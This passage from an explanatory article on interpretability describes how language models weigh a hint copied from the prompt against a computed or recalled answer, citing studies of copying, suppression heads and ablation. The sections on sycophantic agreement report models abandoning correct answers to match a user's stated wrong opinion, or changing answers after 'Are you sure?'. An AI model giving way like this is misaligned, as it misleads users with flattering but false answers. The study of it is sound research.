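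Nikankin and colleagues found that many neurons follow a simple rule, or *heuristic*. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. The problem 226 − 68 fits several such rules, and each neuron involved raises the logit of 158 a little. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough to get the answers right.

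The researchers then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that type's rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It didn't fall further, partly because the other types still supported the correct answer.

One comparison used 50 problems that the model got right and 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but their total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower. If the model failed because it had no suitable heuristics, fewer neurons should have applied to those problems. The difference and the sample were both small, but the result suggests that a model can get a sum wrong while its computing circuit is running, because the circuit adds too little to the correct answer's logit.

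Later research found more structure in this bag of heuristics. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. By intervening on one group, they could selectively change one digit of the answer.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B mainly to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching them off cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

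These 28 neurons form clusters, and each cluster represents where the sum falls in a cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. For 18 + 4, the cluster with a cycle of 10 represents that the sum ends in 2, and the cluster with a cycle of 2 represents only that it is even. Within a cluster, the neurons' vectors add up to a vector that points to the right place in the cycle. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons for odd and even, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers.

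This method has difficulty ruling out 86, the answer produced by forgetting the carry. Since 96 and 86 are 10 apart, they fall in the same place in the cycles of 2, 5 and 10, and only the longer cycles can separate them. A hint of 83 falls in a different place from 96 in all six cycles. Other things being equal, a model that adds this way should therefore favour 96 over 86 by a smaller margin than it favours 96 over 83.

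The model uses the same neurons to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked what month comes six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Sometimes only the conversion fails. Feucht and colleagues took activity from month questions that the model had answered incorrectly and patched it into ordinary addition prompts. The model then output the correct sum in 63% of cases. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to compute, even when the prompt contains no hint.

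It is still an open question how much of this should be called an algorithm. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication does represent the carry explicitly when the numbers are in a suitable format. According to the paper, this does not conflict with the earlier findings, because they come from large models whose training data never required systematic carrying.

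The number of strategies researchers find also depends on their tools. In the joint review that Lindsey and colleagues introduce, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen point out that addition appears in attribution graphs as a set of lookup tables, while other researchers have found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Training a replacement model doesn't preserve such geometry, so a single mechanism can look like many features in a graph.

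### One component behind two answers

The components described so far each favoured one answer or a range of answers, but in the problem (4 + 5) * 3, the same features support two competing answers. In the attribution graph, the features for adding 4 and 5 directly promote the output "9", the correct answer to 4 + 5 alone. They also activate later features that multiply 9 by 3 and promote "27". Other features, which recognise the type of expression, help make "27" the final output, and so Haiku answers correctly.

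Direct logit attribution would count the features for 4 + 5 as support for the wrong answer. But switching them off could easily make the right answer less likely, because the multiplication would lose its input. The terms "cooperating" and "competing" therefore describe paths through the model better than components.

Two whole strategies can also share components. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in a toy transformer with two attention layers. Each prompt contained two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third for the model to label. The third character always matched one of the first two, and each type of character kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore copy the label from the matching example or use the label it had learned in training.

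To tell these apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. A model that copies from the matching example gives the swapped label, while a model that relies on its training gives the usual label. Early in training, copying dominated. Later the model settled on a mixture, relying on what it had learned but needing the correct label to appear somewhere in the prompt. For a long time in between, both strategies were active.

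Both strategies also used the same heads in the second layer to carry a label to the output. They differed in the first layer, which influenced which label those heads attended to. In such a model, measuring how much the second-layer heads add to each logit shows which label is ahead but not which strategy is responsible. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition," a term from game theory.

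### Induction alongside structure inference

Something similar may happen in larger models when they pick up a pattern from the prompt. The kind of copying in the Aunt Sally example is known as *induction*. A model could also work out the structure behind the text and predict from that, which would be closer to computing the answer.

In *Belief or Circuitry*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) looked for both induction and structure inference in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They arranged 16 nouns in a grid or a ring and wrote out long random walks, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. The model had to continue with a neighbour of the last word. It could do this by induction alone, repeating a word that had followed the current one earlier in the walk. If it used structure inference, it would represent the whole grid or ring.

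The researchers then mixed stretches of grid and ring walks in one prompt. When the mix was even, they found both layouts in the model's activity, in separate directions. They argue that pure induction would have produced a single blend. In another experiment, they calculated the average difference between the model's activity on grid walks and on ring walks, then added a multiple of it to the activity while the model read a ring walk. This moved the predictions about 45% of the way towards those for the grid, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that induction and structure inference probably run in parallel and that the residual stream combines their results.

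The evidence for structure inference is weaker than this suggests. Patching late-layer activity from a grid prompt into a ring prompt shifted the predictions almost completely, but that activity would also contain whatever induction heads had copied from the grid prompt. The researchers checked pairs of words that never occurred together in the ring prompt, but the model could have seen those pairs in the grid prompt. Their measure of how far apart neighbouring words lie in the model's activity should have fallen as the ring emerged, but it rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, a change within the margin of error.

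The experiment with the average difference is harder to explain by copying, although it worked much less well for pairs of words missing from the prompt. Andy Arditi argued earlier in 2026 that induction heads account for the model's performance on the original version of the task, without the model inferring any structure. The results are compatible with two strategies running in parallel, but they don't yet rule out his explanation.

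Small models provide clearer evidence that transformers can learn several ways of predicting from context. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced four circuits in a two-layer transformer, each for a different method. One was an induction circuit.

### What the sum leaves out

The margin formula is exact for the last step, from the final vector to the logits, but it treats each component's contribution as fixed, and those contributions depend on one another. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a research note, stresses that each layer adds its output to the stream, but that this output is a non-linear function of the layer's input. If a researcher changes the vector in a middle layer, all the later layers receive a different input, and their contributions can change in ways that addition doesn't predict. The normalisation factor s can also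 change, since it depends on the whole vector.

This matters whenever one circuit affects another. If, in the invented example of 3 × 4, the copying circuit also disturbed the computing circuit's input and cut its contribution from 3.0 to 2.2, "26" would lead by 0.4. Switching off the copying circuit would remove its 2.6 and restore the missing 0.8, so the margin for "12" would go from −0.4 to 3.0, a change of 3.4. Direct logit attribution would put the copying circuit's effect at only 2.6. Such interference can arise upstream, for example if one part of the model redirects the attention of another.

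Contributions can also be negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear information from the residual stream by reading it and adding its negative, and later researchers have identified heads that suppress particular tokens. If such a head takes 1.0 off the logit of "26" in the last example, "12" leads again, by 0.6, even though the computing circuit is no stronger. The two numbers aren't always the only candidates either. Haiku, for example, has a default circuit that favours saying it can't answer.

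## Where in the model the contest is settled

The sum at the last layer determines whether a model outputs 96 or 86, but the outcome may be settled many layers earlier. Both answers might remain possible until the last layer, or the correct one might be ruled out halfway through the model. There are three accounts of what happens.

On the *summing* account, one circuit computes 96 and another copies 86 without affecting each other, and the model gives the answer with the larger total. Ameisen's remark about circuits that barely edge each other out is based on this account.

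On the *suppression* account, some component lowers the logit of one of the answers. It can favor the correct answer, 96, by lowering the logit of the hinted answer, 86, or favor the hint by lowering the logit of 96.

On the *redirection* account, the hint acts earlier, by changing what the model looks up. The heads that would have fetched the correct answer fetch the hinted one instead, so the correct answer never reaches the last position.

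The accounts predict different things when a wrong hint wins:

| Account | Support for the correct answer at the last position | What should bring the correct answer back |
|---|---|---|
| Summing | Builds up, but stays below the hint's | Switching off the heads that copy the hint |
| Suppression | Builds up, then something pushes it down | Switching off the heads that push it down |
| Redirection | Never builds up | Blocking the hint before the model fetches an answer |

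Suppression is also a term in the margin formula, just a negative one, so a model can fit the first two accounts at once.

### Recalled facts against false statements

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, set facts a model had learned against false statements in the prompt. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model that recalls the fact should continue with "Apple", and one that copies should continue with "Google". The main experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. On 10,000 such prompts, the model ranked the false answer above the true one 96% of the time.

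The researchers used the logit lens to track both answers through the layers. At the last position, both logits rose from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end, and the false answer's logit was higher after the fifth layer. This parallel rise looks like summing. But a rising logit for "Apple" is weak evidence that the model recalled who made the iPhone, because the words "was developed by" may raise the logits of companies in general, as "country of" did for countries in the Colosseum example.

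Ortu and colleagues then measured how much each head added to the margin between the two answers. Several heads in the later layers pushed the margin towards the false answer by copying it. Two heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10, supplied about 70% of the total push towards the fact. They did this by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, not by attending to "iPhone" and retrieving "Apple", as one would expect.

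When the researchers ablated both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share rose to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, boosting three heads raised the share of factual answers from 30% to about 50%.

Suppression does take place in GPT-2, but it rarely changes the outcome in normal operation. Out of 10,000 prompts, the model gave about 413 factual answers with the two heads working and about 65 without them. The heads therefore accounted for most of the factual answers, but the model still gave the false answer on nearly all the other prompts when they were working.

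### Copy suppression

L10H7 was already well known. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what it does on ordinary text, using the example "All's fair in love and". The process has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that a word from the context will come next, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
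3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The researchers checked the last two steps in the head's weights. For about 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For about 96%, predicting the token makes the head attend most strongly to that same token. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained, which makes this an unusually complete explanation of a single component.

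Because the head responds to a prediction, it suppresses the copied answer more strongly as copying gets stronger. In the invented example of 3 × 4, raising the copying circuit's contribution to "26" would also strengthen the suppression of "26", so the margin would move by less than the summing account predicts.

The three steps require only a word that appears in the context and that earlier layers are about to repeat, so the head should work against a correct hint as well as a wrong one. Ortu and colleagues had described these heads as supporting factual recall, which suggests that the heads are more selective than this. Two groups from the University of Amsterdam re-examined the question in 2025.

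Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the heads oppose falsehoods by replacing the false statement in each prompt with the true one. For example, the text said that Apple developed the iPhone and then asked for the developer again. Factual answers still declined steadily as the researchers boosted the heads, because the heads were suppressing the correct answer as a copy. In GPT-2, factual answers fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the attention by five and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, and its wrong answers were mostly words like "the" and "also".

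Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the original findings and described the heads as suppressing the counterfactual answer, though at one point as suppressing "the copy mechanism". They only used prompts with false statements, where a head that opposes falsehoods would behave the same way as one that opposes copying. Their results are compatible with general copy suppression, and the test with true statements favours it.

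### How much the GPT-2 result depends on its prompts

Both groups found a more awkward problem, which is that many of the prompts were about products whose names contain the answer, such as the "Honda Aviator". According to Campregher and colleagues, this was true of 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. When the heads' attention was multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the factual answer to 71% of these prompts and 23% of the others. Once the heads had suppressed the false answer, the model could copy the correct one from the product's name. Much of the apparent contest between recall and copying may therefore have been between two answers that the model could copy from the prompt.

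Dotsinski and colleagues also tested the prompts without the false statement, and GPT-2 ranked the fact first on only 5,179 of the 10,000. On the rest, the model may have had no fact to recall, so the 96% is a poor estimate of how often it copies the false statement when it could recall the fact.

The form of the prompt also mattered. The original prompt repeats a sentence almost word for word, which is ideal for induction. Dotsinski and colleagues rewrote the second sentence as a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). On a separately filtered set of these prompts, GPT-2 chose the fact in 49.8% of cases, compared with 5% for the repeated sentence. When a user asks a question and adds an answer, the prompt is usually closer to the rewritten version.

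The effect of an attention head can vary with the subject matter. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the factual one when it is a language. Its average effect across prompts is close to zero, so a search for important heads would miss it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a more recent model, Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of heads that controlled the outcome. They switched off the head that most favoured the false answer and, separately, boosted the two that most favoured the fact. These interventions raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the outcome depends on more heads in this model, or the method misses the important ones. The method ranks heads by what they add directly to the two logits, so it would overlook a head that changes what later heads retrieve.

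### Opinions that redirect the search for an answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found heads of just this kind in the assistant version of the same Llama model. *Sycophantic agreement* means giving up a correct answer to match one the user has stated. The researchers studied it with multiple-choice questions from 15 subjects in science, medicine and engineering, in three versions:

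- The plain prompt contains only the question and its four options. In one example, the correct answer is D, helium.
- The deceptive prompt adds a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is hydrogen.
- The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but exchanges two labels, so that helium becomes B and hydrogen becomes D.

The model's output changes from D to B in both altered versions. After the swap, the model has found the right answer under its new label, but with the opinion, B is wrong. By comparing the two versions, the researchers could separate how the model processes an opinion from how it normally finds an answer and outputs its letter.

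The analysis covers only questions that the model answered correctly without help, in the plain version and every swapped version, but got wrong when the user stated a wrong opinion. Of the questions the model could reliably answer, 32.8% had at least one wrong option that it would adopt from the user.

The logit lens showed no preference among the four letters up to layer 16, where each had a probability of around 25%. From layer 17, the probability rose sharply for the correct letter on the plain prompts and for the user's letter on the deceptive ones. Chen and colleagues call this step *answer retrieval*.

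They then patched the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, from the plain run into each of the other two. The effect of a patch is the share of the original margin that it restores:

recovery = (margin after patching − margin before patching) / (margin in the plain run − margin before patching)

Here the margin is the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the patched run's original answer. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the margin, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's margin.

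Recovery stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17 for the label-swapped prompts, but began to rise around layer 12 for the deceptive prompts. Information that pushes the model towards the user's answer had therefore reached the last position about five layers before any answer was visible there.

Patching individual heads showed that heads from layer 17 onwards mattered for both kinds of prompt, and the heads that mattered most for one also mattered most for the other. Chen and colleagues call them *answer retrieval heads*. A smaller set in the earlier layers, the *opinion heads*, had a strong effect only when the user had stated an opinion.

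Simple classifiers could decode the user's wrong answer from the opinion heads' output, but not the correct one. They could decode the correct answer from the retrieval heads' output on plain prompts, and the user's answer from the same heads' output on deceptive prompts. The same late heads retrieved a different answer in each case, as the redirection account predicts.

Replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with their outputs from the plain run cut sycophantic answers from 100% of the selected questions to 13.5%. Ablating heads gave a similar result. Ablating the most effective single head raised accuracy on the deceptive prompts by 44 percentage points, and no single ablation lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by more than 6 points. In the other two models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads, but it again arrived before answer retrieval.

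#### A pointer to an answer

These models are copying by the swap test, because a different opinion would produce a different output. But they copy differently from the model in the Aunt Sally example. The opinion heads scored low on a standard test for copying tokens. Eight of the ten most important heads remained in the top ten when the user described the answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. The overlap was the same on trivia questions without answer options.

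Chen and colleagues also moved the output of opinion heads from one trivia question to an unrelated one. If this output contained the answer itself, the wrong answer from the first question should have become more likely on the second. It did, but only about a fifth as much as when they moved the output of retrieval heads. They conclude that opinion heads mainly carry a reference to the user's preferred answer, such as "the one the user mentioned", rather than the answer itself, and that the retrieval heads then follow this reference.

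The correct answer may still be represented elsewhere in the model, because redirection requires only that it doesn't reach the last position. If Llama marks the right option with "correct answer" features, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the question about the Second World War, it may still mark helium as correct while its retrieval heads fetch hydrogen.

#### "Are you sure?"

In another experiment, after the model answered correctly, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions, even though the user had suggested no alternative for a hint-copying circuit to copy.

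When the user expressed doubt without naming an answer, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user named one. Some of the other six promoted a change of answer, although they had worked slightly against sycophantic agreement when the user named an answer. Several of these heads encoded the model's original, correct answer after the pushback. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress that answer, which allows the model to choose another option.

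This is the clearest case so far of suppression working against a correct answer, but the evidence is weaker than for the opinion heads, because finding that a head encodes an answer doesn't show that it lowers that answer's logit. The effect also varies greatly between models. Mistral gave way on 10.7% of questions and Gemma on 0.8%, which left too few Gemma examples to analyse.

### A shift in the late layers

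An earlier study seems at first to place the contest later in the model. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a randomly chosen wrong opinion. The models agreed with the opinion in 63.7% of cases on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference, but the models agreed more often with "I believe" than with "they believe", by an average of 13.6%.

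For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used the logit lens to give each option x a score at every layer:

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

The leading option scores 1, the last scores 0, and a close runner-up scores nearly 1. The runs with and without an opinion were similar in the early layers and began to differ around layers 16 to 19, with the opinion becoming dominant at about layer 19.

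Wang and colleagues found that, with an opinion in the prompt, the model never strongly preferred the correct answer at any layer, although the paper's title suggests that it first settles on the truth and then abandons it. If both answers had kept strong support to the end, the correct one should have scored well even while losing. The finding therefore counts against a simple contest at the output and fits redirection.

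It also fits the timing Chen and colleagues found. The logit lens shows an answer only once the unembedding matrix can decode it, so it detects the shift from about layer 17 but misses the opinion signal that arrives around layer 12. The late shift appears in both studies, and patching also reveals its earlier cause.

Wang and colleagues also used patching, but their results give little evidence about where the contest is settled. They patched layer 32, which they identified as the point where the two runs differ most, though elsewhere the paper puts this peak around layer 23. Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, so replacing the activity there is close to replacing the output, and it is unsurprising that this made the model more or less sycophantic. They also kept questions the model couldn't answer, so some of its agreement may reflect ignorance.

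### Copying is easier to induce than recall is to restore

If the hint wins by redirecting the model early, its effect should be hard to undo at a late stage. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tested how easily they could push three small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from copying to recall and from recall to copying.

The researchers began with pairs of contexts that contained the same false answer. For example, one question asked which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, and the correct answer is Antarctica. One context stated that the ridge was in the Americas, while the other mentioned the Americas in a sentence about gardening. The researchers averaged the model's activity over many contexts of each kind and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's activity that separates irrelevant context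 from relevant context. Adding the vector should make the model ignore the context, and subtracting it should make the model copy the answer from the context.

Both worked, but restoring recall was harder than inducing copying. Subtracting three times the vector was enough to induce copying, whether at the false answer, the subject of the question or the last token, with little loss of fluency. Restoring recall required adding thirty times the vector. This worked only at the position of the false answer, and it sharply raised *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, used here to check fluency.

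When Farahani and colleagues added the vector at the false answer, later layers attended less to that answer and more to the subject, and the remembered fact became more probable than the copied answer. Adding the vector at the last token reduced copying but didn't bring the fact back. They conclude that the context has already prevailed by then. Under the summing account, weakening the copy at the last token should have brought the fact back, so this result favours redirection.

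Copying was easier to induce in terms of the size of the push, the choice of position and the loss of fluency, but recall had the higher success rate. For Gemma2-2B on one set of questions, the best intervention for recall restored the fact in 66% of cases, while the best one for copying succeeded in 34%. The tenfold difference in scale is only a rough measure, because the vector differed from layer to layer.

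The prompt may also have contributed to the asymmetry. It instructed the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one and to use their own knowledge otherwise, which should make copying easier to induce. It's hard to tell how much of the asymmetry comes from the models themselves without repeating the experiment with this instruction removed.

### Why switching off a component can mislead

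Many of these findings rest on ablation, which assumes that the rest of the model keeps working as before, though it often doesn't. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts, such as which sport a person played. They measured each layer's importance both by how much it added directly to the logit of the model's top answer and by how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer.

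For most layers, ablation had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution. It should have had a larger one, because it removes that contribution and can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. When the researchers switched off attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 began to contribute more. They named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

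Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit somewhat, also compensated by lowering it less when the attention layer that promoted that answer was removed. In the model's middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a copying circuit adds 5.0 to the logit of "26" and a computing circuit adds 3.0 to the logit of "12". The model outputs 26, which leads by 2.0. Without compensation, switching off the copying circuit should give "12" a lead of 3.0. But if later components restore 70% of the lost 5.0, "26" keeps 3.5 and the model still outputs it, now with a lead of 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the copying circuit had not contributed to the answer.

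Copy suppression is one source of this effect. McDougall and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went shopping, and Mary handed some milk to", where the next word should be "John". Three attention heads copy "John" to the output, and two others, L10H7 and L11H10, partly suppress it. When the researchers ablated the three copying heads, the two suppressing heads had less to suppress, so their negative contributions shrank. This accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads, which had done little before, also began to copy "John".

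L11H10 also often takes over when L10H7 is missing, because the answer L10H7 would have suppressed is still there for L11H10 to act on. Ablating either head alone could therefore make it look much less important than it is. Ortu and colleagues avoided this problem by ablating both at once.

Other heads can compensate for one that is switched off, which usually hides its effect, so negative results are less reliable than positive ones. Compensation can't easily explain the large gain in accuracy from switching off single opinion heads in Llama. In Mistral and Gemma, the best single ablation raised accuracy by only 16 to 18 percentage points. The opinion signal may be spread over many heads in those models, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but other heads may also have compensated for the missing one.

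### From recalled facts to calculation

When a prompt states a falsehood and a base model such as GPT-2 then completes the same sentence, the evidence fits a sum of contributions in which copying usually prevails and copy suppression works against it. When a user offers an opinion before an assistant answers a factual question, redirection fits best. When a user asks "Are you sure?", the leading but tentative explanation is suppression of the earlier answer. These experiments also differ in their models and methods, so the task may not be the only reason for the different results.

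Almost all of this evidence concerns recalled facts. Chen and colleagues left out mathematics because they expected it to work differently. A model can fetch "helium" from the position of an option, but no position in 57 + 39 contains 96, so the model has to construct the answer by combining the two numbers.

Redirection would then have to mean something slightly different. The heads that normally bring the two numbers to the last position would attend to the 86 instead, so later layers would have nothing to add. If the two numbers still arrived, the model could compute 96 while it copied 86, and the summing account would apply.

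The hint may have an advantage because it is in the prompt from the start and can reach the last position before the sum exists. In the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, the correct sum became readable only in the higher layers. But the hint's earlier arrival doesn't by itself stop the model from computing the sum, and a late contribution counts as much in the final total as an early one.

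Patching could show which account is right for sums that a model can do but gets wrong when given a hint. Researchers could block only the attention heads that carry the hinted 86. If the model then answers 96 only because other heads have started attending to the 57 and the 39 again, the hint must have been redirecting the model. If those heads were attending to both numbers before the block, and the support for 96 was already there, the hint had outweighed that support.

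## Why training on the next token rewards copying

Nobody programs a language model to copy an answer from its prompt. The heads that do this develop during training, and Ameisen's bet was that pretraining is enough to produce them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. In training text, an answer stated earlier usually predicts the answer stated later.
2. A single copying mechanism works for every subject, while a model has to learn to compute task by task.
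3. Training rewards the right token, whatever route produced it.
4. Once copying predicts the token well, little pressure remains to learn the computation.

Each premise is plausible, but each also has a weak spot.

### Answers that appear twice

A worked solution in a textbook often gives the result of a calculation and repeats it in the last sentence. A news report may give a figure in the headline and again in the text. In both cases, a model can predict the second occurrence by copying the first.

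Ameisen's claim that the answers in maths text are mostly correct is an informed guess. He gave no figures for how often answers recur or how often the earlier one is wrong. Some answers are wrong. For example, a student may post on a forum that 57 + 39 is 86, and someone may reply that it's 96. But such texts often contain clues, such as "where did I go wrong?", so a model can learn when to copy and when not to. Ameisen's claim is probably true on average, which is enough for training to reward copying in general, but not in every context.

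### Induction heads

The basic copying mechanism is the *induction head*, which works together with a second head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "57 + 39 = 96" and later "57 + 39 =" again:

1. In the earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and records what that token was. At the 96, it records an equals sign.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second equals sign looks for a position with a record that matches the current token. It finds the 96.
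3. The induction head copies the 96 to the current position, which raises the logit of 96.

(If the text contains several sums, one equals sign isn't enough to find the right answer, and the model has to match more of what came before.)

None of these steps depends on what the tokens mean, and Sabry and Belz (2025) used this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models with up to a billion parameters, some on ordinary text alone and others on ordinary text mixed with snippets in which 20 random tokens appeared twice in the same order. The snippets made induction heads more active, but models trained only on ordinary text also developed these heads and depended on them more. When the researchers ablated the 2% of heads in each layer with the strongest induction behaviour, the models trained only on ordinary text lost the most ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

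Training doesn't produce every kind of copying this easily, though. Some of the models were trained with snippets that repeated the random tokens in reverse order, but they developed almost no heads for copying backwards.

Computing can be less piecemeal, and copying less general, than a simple contrast between them suggests. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for sums, months and weekdays, so different tasks can share computation. Copying also involves more than one mechanism. If a user asks for 57 + 39 and adds "I got 86", there is no equals sign before the 86, so simple induction may have nothing to match. The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found in an assistant scored low on a standard test for copying tokens. Training readily produces copying through induction heads, but following a hint in a chat often requires an additional mechanism, which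 may be harder to learn.

### The push that copying leaves over

Pretraining minimises the *cross-entropy loss*. For a single prediction, this is

L = −log p(y)

where y is the token that actually comes next and log is the natural logarithm. Only the final probability enters the formula. If the model gives 96 a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05, whether the model added the numbers or copied the answer.

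For each separate prediction, training rewards the right token regardless of how the model produced it. This is less true over the whole training text, because two circuits that agree on one text will disagree on another. A copying circuit gives a high loss wherever the earlier answer is wrong, and it doesn't help where there is no earlier answer.

The last premise, that successful copying leaves little pressure to compute, follows from the slope of the loss. Written in terms of logits, the loss is

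L = −z(y) + log(sum of exp(z(b)) over all tokens b)

Differentiating with respect to the correct token's logit gives

dL/dz(y) = p(y) − 1

Training changes the model in the direction that lowers the loss, so it pushes the correct logit up with a strength of 1 − p(y). This push then passes back through the network to every component that could raise that logit. A computing circuit that is only beginning to form therefore receives a push in proportion to whatever probability copying has left over. Some invented figures show how much this can differ:

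| What the text says before the answer | Probability of the correct answer | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model can copy | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The correct answer, which the model copies | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A wrong answer, which the model copies | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With a correct hint, the push is 18 times weaker than without one.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Shared Prefixes Hide*, measured a similar effect in *distillation*, in which a small student model writes a solution and a stronger teacher model scores each token. They looked at tokens to which the student gave a probability of at least 95% but the teacher gave a lower one, and at tokens on which the two models nearly agreed. Together these groups made up about three quarters of all tokens but less than 0.5% of the training signal, measured at the logits. When the researchers restricted the student's access to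 its earlier reasoning, the same tokens' share of the signal rose to between 16% and 23%.

The earlier reasoning had evidently been making these tokens easy to predict and the updates small. Hiding parts of that reasoning throughout training raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on six maths benchmarks from 28.3% to 32.8%, even though the model could see all its reasoning when tested. Pretraining has no teacher model, so agreement with a teacher can't weaken the signal there. The context that made tokens easy to predict in this experiment was also the student's own reasoning, not a hint. But the experiment shows that helpful context can weaken training enough to affect what a model learns.

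### The path-star task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that a weaker training signal can prevent a model from learning a computation at all, not just slow its learning. The paper attributes this to *teacher forcing*, the standard way to train on the next token. During training, the model predicts each token of an answer from the correct tokens before it, not from its own output. When it predicts the third token, for example, the correct first two are already in its input.

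They tested this with a graph shaped like a star, in which several paths lead outwards from a central node. Here is a small example with two paths:

5 → 12 → 31 → 8

5 → 40 → 17 → 22

The prompt lists the connections (5 → 12, 40 → 17 and so on) in random order, then names the start, 5, and a goal, such as 22. The model should write the path from start to goal: 5, 40, 17, 22. The only difficult step is the first, from 5 to either 12 or 40. A simple method is to work backwards from the goal. Only 17 leads to 22, and only 40 leads to 17, so the first step must be 40. The model has to work this out internally before it writes 40.

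Teacher forcing makes the rest of the path much easier to predict. When the model has to predict the 17, the correct 40 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the connection that begins with 40 and copy the number after it. An induction head can do this. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

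The look-up can't predict the first step, because 5 has several connections. Early in training, learning to predict the later nodes could help with this step by training the model to trace the path backwards, one connection at a time. Once the look-up predicts those nodes almost perfectly, 1 − p(y) is close to zero and they provide almost no training signal. Only the first step can then train the model to use the backward method, and its signal is poor because a model that traces all but one of the connections correctly ends up at an arbitrary node and does no better than a guess. With C possible operations for each of n steps, training may have to search through C^n combinations with no sign of progress along the way.

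Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs of each shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Two were transformers, a small one trained from scratch and GPT-2 large, which had already had ordinary pretraining. The third, Mamba, has a different architecture. All three did about as well as a model that picks a path at random, or worse. These are the results for GPT-2 large:

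| Graph | Random choice | Standard training | Training with the answer hidden | Training on the reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

To check that the models were using the look-up, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step. On graphs with up to ten paths, the models continued from that step to the end of its path in at least 95% of cases, whether or not the path led to the goal.

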